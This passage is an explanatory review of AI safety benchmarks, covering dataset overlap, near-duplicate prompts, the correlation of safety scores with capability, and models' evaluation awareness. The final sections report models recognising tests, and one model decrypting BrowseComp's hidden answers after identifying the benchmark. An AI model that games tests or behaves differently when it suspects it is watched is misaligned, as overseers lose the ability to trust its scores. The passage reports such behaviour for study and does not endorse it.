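The mix of subjects also affects what the total score means. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences account for 9%. A model could score about 74% by answering 90% of the mathematics questions and 63% of the rest correctly, or by scoring 74% in every subject. A historian could not use the total to choose between these two models.

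The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October 2026 and reported a score of 68% in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Better questions should make the score a more accurate measure of academic knowledge, but it still doesn't measure open-ended work. The smaller set also makes the score less precise, since chance alone would typically move a score of 68% by about 1.5 percentage points. The 68% is not directly comparable with the 74.2% because both the models and the questions differ.

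## Counts and audits of the datasets used in AI safety research

Researchers use safety benchmarks to measure harmful, dishonest or otherwise unsafe behaviour in models. Many are lists of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with a crime, and the score is the share it refuses. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, and "red teaming" is the search for prompts and situations that make a model misbehave.

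The counts by Koch and colleagues end in 2020, before most of this work began. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) lists 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, only nine of which date from 2020 or earlier. Companies that release models have used few of these datasets, and rarely the same ones. Academic research on jailbreaks is closer to the concentration Koch and colleagues described, because much of it relies on AdvBench, HarmBench and datasets derived from them.

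### Open safety datasets and their use

Röttger and colleagues found keyword searches of little use, because they returned thousands of papers and still missed relevant datasets whose papers don't use the word "safety". In January 2024 the team published a list of 44 datasets on a website and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit. Readers suggested 51 more, and the team found another 49 in the references of all these datasets' papers. The review covers text datasets that anyone can download. It uses a broad definition of safety that includes social bias, toxic language, dangerous instructions, moral values and "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

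The number of datasets grew fastest after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers published 17 of them in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are in English only, so a model could score well on most of them and still answer dangerous requests in another language.

Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 (57.6%) reused material from older datasets. Ten were made entirely from older material and 24 partly. In 2023, 10 of 43 datasets (23.3%) reused older material. Röttger and colleagues see the increase as a sign that the field is maturing. It also means that the number of datasets has been growing faster than the amount of independent test material.

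To find out which datasets people use, the team looked at 29 model releases, which covered the top 50 entries on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2024, and at nine popular benchmark suites.

| Dataset | What it tests | Model releases using it (of 29) | Suites using it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common human falsehoods | 8 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answering questions | 6 | 3 |
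| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic language when completing a text | 3 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic language when completing a text | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Responses to varied red-team attacks | 3 | 2 or fewer |

Developers published no safety results for 13 of the 29 releases. They published some for the other 16, but used private data for 11 of these, including three for which they used only private data. Altogether, developers reported results on 14 open datasets, six of them only once.

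These figures imply that the 14 datasets had between 35 and 38 uses in all, with TruthfulQA and BBQ accounting for nearly two-fifths of them. Counting only the datasets in use, as Koch and colleagues did, gives a corrected Gini coefficient of about 0.4, lower than their 0.60 for the median machine learning task. Including the other 130 datasets in the catalogue raises it to about 0.95, but this is not a fair measure for the newest datasets, some of which appeared after the models did.

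The releases had little in common, which neither coefficient shows. Two of the 29 releases picked at random would have about a 7% chance of both having results on TruthfulQA, the most popular dataset. The suites also overlapped little, with 17 of their 26 datasets appearing in only one suite. Röttger and colleagues call the practice "highly idiosyncratic" and say it draws on a small fraction of the available datasets. Both descriptions are right, because developers took a few tests from a large pool and mostly took different ones. For comparing models, this is closer to the fragmentation of the geospatial field than to the concentration of image recognition.

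The five popular datasets in the table date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the catalogue is newer. Two of them ask a model to finish a piece of text, which is not how people use chatbots. Developers often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability, which is relevant to the "safetywashing" criticism that some safety scores mainly reflect general capability.

### What developers report in 2026

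Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the test results that developers published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the developers reported results on the same few capability tests, such as MMLU and SWE-bench Verified. Most of the results are missing for nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, including BBQ and HarmBench. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

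Stanford HAI adds that the companies test for safety internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The institute chose the nine tests itself, so a developer that published results on another public safety test would still have empty entries.

OpenAI describes its internal tests in more detail than many developers do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public account of the model's risks and how it tested the model, reports that the main tests of harmful answers come from difficult examples in the company's user traffic. OpenAI introduced these tests because its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated". It has also dropped two tests of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) because recent models had saturated them. The company warns that scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with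 the new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change.

Tests like these make a new model look better than its predecessors, for the same reason that filtering the questions lowered early scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*. OpenAI built the user-traffic tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The prompts for its fixed jailbreak test came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead over them comes from the way OpenAI chose the prompts. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, which guards against GPT-6 Astra having learned the test but still leaves the older models at a disadvantage.

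*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models. Over 90% covered technical topics, but safety topics often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the amount of safety language in a card depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is. Many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it.

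Companies' private tests are less exposed to contamination, but outsiders cannot check them for errors or repeated questions, and each company's score comes from a different test.

### Why some safety benchmarks catch on

Academic researchers have to rely mainly on public datasets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, ten of whom reused existing ones. Some of the ten said few datasets had been available when they did their research. Others chose a dataset because earlier papers in their area had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. Researchers gave much the same reason for using GLUE.

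Researchers who reuse a dataset also adopt its makers' idea of harm, which the interviewees rarely questioned. One exception was a researcher who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies choose their tests.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for features that widely adopted safety benchmarks share. They collected 31 benchmark papers from between November 2022 and November 2024 on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model's invention of false information). They compared these with 382 other papers on the same topics, taken from four reading lists that researchers maintain on GitHub. Because no central record shows which benchmarks people run, they measured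 adoption mainly by citations per day, excluding self-citations. The benchmark papers had more GitHub stars than the other papers but not significantly more citations.

Two doctoral researchers, working separately, then tried to run each benchmark's code. They allowed up to four hours for setup and repairs, and the team kept the better of the two results.

| Outcome | Benchmark papers |
|---|---|
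| Code ran without changes | 12 (39%) |
| Code ran after changes | 9 |
| Code did not run | 3 |
| No public code to run | 7 |

Chu and colleagues report that 39% of repositories run unmodified and 61% need changes, but both figures are shares of all 31 papers, including those with no code. Among the 24 papers that came with code, the code ran unmodified for half.

Author prominence was most strongly linked with adoption. The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the benchmark's citations per day. An author's h-index is the largest number h for which the author has h papers with at least h citations each.

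Papers whose code ran without changes also had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code, while papers whose code needed repairs did not. But the difference between the two groups with working code was not significant, so the evidence links adoption more clearly to working code than to convenience.

Code quality, as measured by automatic tools such as Pylint, which checks programs for errors and poor style, had no significant correlation with adoption. But only 27 of the benchmarks had a public repository. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach almost 0.4 to be statistically significant, and more after the team's correction for testing many correlations at once. The study could therefore have missed a modest preference for well-written code.

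Chu and colleagues stress that these are correlations and do not establish causes. Famous authors may attract attention whatever they publish, make better benchmarks, or be quicker to spot topics that are about to become popular. Causation could also run the other way. A successful benchmark adds to its authors' citation totals, although it can raise an h-index by at most one. Its users also report faults, which gives the authors a reason to keep the code working. Separating these explanations would take something like an experiment in which researchers released equally good benchmarks with and without a famous name, or with and without working code.

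Results can also become incomparable when researchers repair the same code in different ways. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems because OpenAI changed the library in a way that broke older programs. One tester rewrote the calls to the library, and the other patched around them. Two research groups could likewise make different repairs and publish scores under the same benchmark's name without mentioning the difference.

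### Near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests from 2023, and HarmBench, a more structured collection from 2024, are often used to test jailbreaks and defences. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had noticed that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Another had found that most prompts in BeaverTails, a larger dataset, were rewordings of the same harmful actions.

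Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of prompts within each dataset they studied and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity score passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to others. At 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies.

No agreed threshold separates similar prompts from different ones, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same comparison on an equal-sized sample of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the arithmetic problems. HarmBench had a much smaller share of duplicates than AdvBench. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the matching arithmetic sample.

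The 11% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. AdvBench prompts are mostly one-sentence commands with similar openings, and two short texts of the same form can get a high similarity score even when they concern different crimes. Arithmetic problems are longer and describe different situations. The 45% figure at the stricter threshold is better evidence that many prompts repeat the same request.

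Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data services to AI developers and so benefits if free public datasets look poor. However, both datasets are public, so anyone can check them for duplicates. The interviewees also noticed the repetition in AdvBench independently. Golchin and Wetter also report that models' low failure rates on these prompts did not carry over to reworded ones.

Researchers still use AdvBench despite the criticism. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "520 distinct harmful behaviors" and relies on its diversity to estimate which parts of a model matter for safety. According to Golchin and Wetter, over 5,700 papers on Google Scholar had cited AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives, which include StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Citation counts like this one measure influence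 more than use.

### How duplicates and shared sources shrink the evidence

A duplicate adds little information, because a model that refuses one version of a request will usually refuse the other. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, since people in the same household also tend to give similar answers. If a test has n prompts in groups of m similar ones, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then the test is worth about

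n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent prompts. For example, 500 prompts in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth 500/4.2, or about 119. For a model that fails on 4% of the prompts, chance would typically move the score by 0.9 percentage points if all 500 were independent, and by 1.8 points with 119. Two defences that differ by two points might look clearly different under the first calculation but not under the second.

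*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, corrects for near-duplicates in one of its own question sets. Of the 200 questions, 38, all from a single source dataset, nearly repeated others, so *FUSE* counts the set as 162 independent questions. Treating all 200 as independent would have made the margin of error too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or about 1.11.

Duplicates can also shift the score, because a request that appears ten times gets ten times the weight. The model looks safer than it is if it refuses that request, and more dangerous than it is if it answers. Golchin and Wetter expect duplicates to make models look safer, which is plausible because developers are more likely to have trained their models to refuse the most familiar requests.

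Using several tests would normally make up for having too few prompts in each, but it helps less when the tests have a common source. Suppose five equally large tests all share the same half of their prompts, and the other half is new in each. The chance errors in any two of their scores then have a correlation of 0.5. By the same formula, with n and m both 5, the five tests are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. If a paper shows that a defence works on all five, readers may count this as five confirmations.

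The common source also makes the tests agree more often. In a re-ranking experiment, five such tests would probably rank models similarly. This could look like evidence against the benchmark lottery, but the agreement would partly reflect the same prompts appearing five times. Lin and Lin's crowding weights would correct for this only if the tests' written descriptions revealed the common source.

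Datasets for training and testing can have common sources too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examined how safety-related text seen late in a model's initial training affects its later behaviour. A search of that text's source data before testing found 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520. The study then scored models only on the BeaverTails prompts that did not overlap. Without this check, it could have mistaken memorisation for safe behaviour on almost a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts.

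Repeated prompts are one of several sources of error. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable automatic judges can prevent fair comparisons of attacks and defences.

### Five benchmarks that cover different harms

Some safety benchmarks have the opposite problem and overlap very little. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, a dataset from the company GretelAI, and AILuminate, an industry test from the consortium MLCommons. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. They then reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map and used an algorithm to group the points into clusters.

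The prompts formed six clusters, and GPT-4 suggested labels for them, such as hate, illegal weapons and criminal planning. The five benchmarks covered the clusters very unevenly. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy, while WildGuardMix had many about suicide and self-harm.

The team measured how distinct the clusters were with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), so it is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The average was 0.47, so a typical prompt was about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one. The clusters are real but overlap at the edges, and a second method suggested five instead of six.

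Some of the separation may come from how the prompts were written. The median prompt was over 700 characters long in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 in the other three. Bennion and colleagues also used a confidence level of 85% instead of the usual 95%. Two of the four researchers, Shaona Ghosh and Nouha Dziri, had helped to make two of the benchmarks.

The study compares prompts and includes no models' scores, so it can't show that the five benchmarks rank models differently, but they could. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests about privacy and 90% of those about self-harm, and model B does the reverse. On a test with 80% privacy prompts and 20% self-harm prompts, A scores 97.2% and B scores 91.8%. On a test with the opposite mix, the scores swap, and a developer could honestly report either result as a measure of safety.

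In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest weighting each type of harm by how often requests involving it appear in real conversations. They multiply this frequency by the share of such requests that a model fails to refuse. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Requests involving hate were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations, so by this calculation the model would fail to refuse about six times as many of them. The frequencies for violence and sexual content appear to be swapped in the paper's table, so the results for those two categories are unreliable.

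Frequency does not measure how severe a harm is, and a rare request can matter far more than a common one. Yu and colleagues recommend also accounting for severity, but few existing benchmarks do. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

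They also sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk each one covers. In 170 of the 210 (81%), the makers had chosen known types of harm and fixed the prompts in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand, five cover documented problems that safety tests usually ignore, and two look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. This sorting takes judgment, but a few disputed cases would not change the overall imbalance. A developer who used all 210 benchmarks would still learn very little about unfamiliar harms.

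## Correlation studies of safety scores and general capability

More capable models score higher on some safety benchmarks even when nobody has tried to make them safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how common this is. Its title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety.

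### How the study measured capability

The team used 26 chat models, which developers have trained to answer users, and 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text. They collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, and rescaled every benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, its capabilities score is

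cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ

The weights wⱼ come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce larger differences. Benchmarks on which the same models do well get similar weights, and a benchmark unrelated to the rest gets a weight near zero. If all twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

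This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models, much like the common factor later studies found in capability scores. Ren and colleagues then reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability number and each safety benchmark. A negative correlation therefore means more capable models did worse on safety.

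| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Common falsehoods | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| Supervising AI on very hard tasks | GPQA | 0.78 |
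| Supervising AI on very hard tasks | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Text altered to fool models | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP (biology, chemistry, hacking) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675, and the team treated anything below 0.4 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The tests most correlated with capability had similar correlations with training compute, such as 0.92 for QuALITY.

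The share of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes GPQA, a science test, and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, because researchers use them in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Without these two, the share would be lower. Correlations near the cut-off are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.1 to 0.65. The low correlations for the three jailbreak attacks are not independent findings, because all three used the same HarmBench requests.

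### Different scores for the same property

Two tests of the same property could correlate very differently with capability. BBQ has ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't contain the answer and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype, and "disambiguated" questions, where the passage contains the answer. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the disambiguated ones. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

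Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows most clearly how this can happen. A common measure is the Brier score, which is lower for better models and splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose model A is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while model B is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But A's Brier score is 0.21 and B's is about 0.05, so B looks far better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure built from the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

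### What a research programme would reward

Suppose a laboratory funds whichever training method most improves its models' truthfulness score. Method A makes the model better at everything and raises the score from 60 to 66. Method B teaches the model to admit when it doesn't know, which raises the score from 60 to 63 with no change in capability. The laboratory will choose A. But if past models gained five points of truthfulness for each unit of capability, and A added 1.2 units, then a larger model would have gained the same six points anyway. Only B made what Ren and colleagues call differential progress, an improvement in safety relative to capability.

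Developers reported TruthfulQA more often than any other open safety dataset in the releases Röttger and colleagues examined, so the example is plausible. Ren and colleagues think safetywashing happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants from funders who care about safety, and other people tend to label whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

One answer is to compare methods only on the same starting model, but this would not catch method A, which changes the model's capability, unless the laboratory also measured capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that such practices last, because early researchers on image corruption proposed measures that adjusted for a model's general accuracy and later researchers stopped using them. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend choosing benchmarks that correlate only weakly with capability, and reporting the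 correlation for each new benchmark.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as the team acknowledges. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures something separate from capability, either. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, is as closely tied to capability as QuALITY is, with the sign reversed, because knowledge of dangerous biology is still knowledge. Nobody could use WMDP for safetywashing, since training a larger model lowers the score, but it can't show that safety and capability are separate properties.

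### Objections and replies

The correlations come from comparing finished models, and newer models are often both more capable and more heavily trained for safety. A commenter called shash42 made this point under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's summary of the paper. If developers add more safety training to every release, safety scores will rise along with capability even if capability itself doesn't improve safety. If they start removing dangerous knowledge from new models, WMDP's correlation will turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by adding heavily safety-trained models to the sample.

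Adam Khoja, a co-author who posts as adamk, largely agreed. He wrote that the correlations don't show a causal link and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought they made the most sense among models trained in similar ways.

The base models had not had the training that turns a model into a safe assistant, so they offer a partial check on whether that training explains the correlations. Among them, the correlation with capability was 0.70 for TruthfulQA, 0.64 for MT-Bench and −0.66 for sycophancy, compared with 0.81, 0.79 and −0.67 among chat models. So safety training can't explain most of these three correlations. The check is of little use for jailbreaks, because resisting them depends on refusal training that base models lack.

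Another objection is that a property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A model that knows more about drug interactions will give fewer dangerous answers to patients. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that if a problem shrinks as models grow, developers will solve it in the normal course of business, so safety researchers should work on the problems that remain. They link this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake those that don't.

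This advice assumes that the problem shrinks fast enough. If a more capable model makes dangerous mistakes in 1% of cases instead of 10%, that may be acceptable in a chat assistant whose answers someone checks. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions without supervision would still make about 100 dangerous mistakes. The advice also assumes that the trend continues. The team notes in its post that TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy may change in the same way. Higher scores also do not make AI safer overall, because dangerous knowledge rises too.

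A correlation also doesn't measure how much a score rises with capability, which, as the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out, is what matters for safetywashing. If every model scores between 90 and 91, in exact order of capability, the correlation is 1, but the most capable model scores at most a point higher than the least capable. A safety method that raised the score to 97 would stand out. Khoja agreed that the spread of scores was the more natural way to put this, though he thought the point usually but not always held.

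### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The broadest follow-up supports part of the original finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They excluded eight benchmarks because the top models had saturated them or because formatting problems had distorted the rankings. They then compared how strongly benchmarks for the same property agreed with each other and with benchmarks for other properties.

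Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other, and the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were the exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise a refusal score by making a model more cautious without making it more capable. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later.

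Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

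Test format may explain some of these correlations. When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared scoring format mattered about twice as much as a shared subject. Some of the tests that Ren and colleagues found to correlate closely with capability, such as GPQA and their version of TruthfulQA, are multiple choice, like many capability tests. Jailbreak tests usually involve grading free text. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses a language model to grade free text, and its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with capability.

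Results for agents are less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with MMLU and with GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had counted as a safety benchmark. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the sample to about 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, but the uncertainty around both changes was wide enough to include no change.

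Small samples produced several misleading results in this work. One safety score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. Random groups of seven from those 18 models produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, a quarter of the time. Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are a better sample than seven, but this variation is a good reason not to rely on their moderate correlations.

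Wang and colleagues also came closest to Khoja's suggestion of comparing like with like, by measuring the correlation between capability and safety within single developers. It varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Only six developers had enough models for this analysis, and few of them had many. Still, models with similar capability differed in safety from one developer to another, as one would expect if developers' choices matter.

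The scoring rule can also make less capable models look safer. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each one it completes, so an agent that tries to help and fails counts as safe. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable. But after they adjusted for capability, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test. The two benchmarks evidently capture some information about willingness to help with harm that MMLU and GPQA don't, although the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97).

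Other studies point in different directions:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its safety in areas such as cybersecurity.
- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks report preliminary evidence of more capable models being easier to attack or misbehaving more on their own.
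- *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and three factors explained 77%, so there may be no one "safety" for capability to correlate with.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and shows that the correlation between capability and safety depends on what a study holds constant. Across the 100 model-language combinations, general accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, which makes capable models look safer. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so models did not resist attacks better in the languages where they were unusually capable. This does not refute Ren and colleagues, because subtracting the averages also removes the differences between strong and weak models that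 they set out to study.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety scores can also rise with capability because more capable models are better at noticing that they are in a test. Suppose two models both refuse 99% of harmful requests when they suspect a test and 90% when they don't. The less capable model recognises 40% of the test prompts as tests, so it scores 93.6%. The more capable one recognises 95% and scores 98.6%. Neither suspects a test when talking to real users, so both refuse 90% of their harmful requests, but a correlation study would record the more capable model as safer.

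Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

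Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, choosing the most revealing questions for each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger models were better at recognizing when they were being tested.

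Some of the models' measured ability to spot tests may come from the choice of real transcripts. Li and colleagues found that every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. Which model appeared in the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, and in a fair comparison it would have explained none. They treat their results as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so otherwise.

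Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unprompted signs that six open models could tell when they were being tested. In each model, a pattern of internal activity separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A language model grader found no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' answers, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, their answers mentioned tests more often. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether it distinguishes tests from real use.

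The test prompts came from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MASK (an honesty test), and the real prompts came from logs of user conversations. School arithmetic problems like those in GSM8K differ from ordinary chat in many ways, so the internal signal may partly reflect topic and style.

None of these figures measures how much recognition changes a model's safety score. Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell they are being tested, and leave open whether they act on it. They cite experiments in which changing the internal signal of this recognition also changed safety-related behaviour. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside organisation declined to issue an assessment of a leading model in 2026 because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

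### Well-known tests and new ones

A model that has read about a public benchmark in its training data could recognise that benchmark by name. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, after noticing a question's odd structure. According to The Decoder, it then found the encryption method and password in the benchmark's public code, found a copy of the encrypted file on Hugging Face, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It could do this only because the test was public. This single case doesn't show how often this happens.

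The best available comparison is in Li and colleagues' results for 13 benchmarks. The hardest to recognise as a test was Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and makes up a new conversation each time. This would be expected if models recognise familiar tests more easily, but it could also be due to Petri's format, which uses long simulated conversations instead of single questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave Petri transcripts average ratings above 0.9, where 1 means certainly a test.

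The wording of the task and of the question also affected whether models classified a task as a test. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from SWE-bench, a well-known public benchmark, it classified none of them as tests, because fixing a bug looks like ordinary work. It classified nearly all of them as tests when asked where they came from. One task from GDPval, a benchmark of office work, included a note that the final message would be graded. Claude and Gemini treated this note as proof of a test, which required no familiarity with GDPval.

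These results don't separate the effects of a test's fame and its format. To separate the two, researchers could write new questions in the exact style of an old public benchmark and mix them with the old ones. If models then flagged the old questions more often, fame would be the likely reason.
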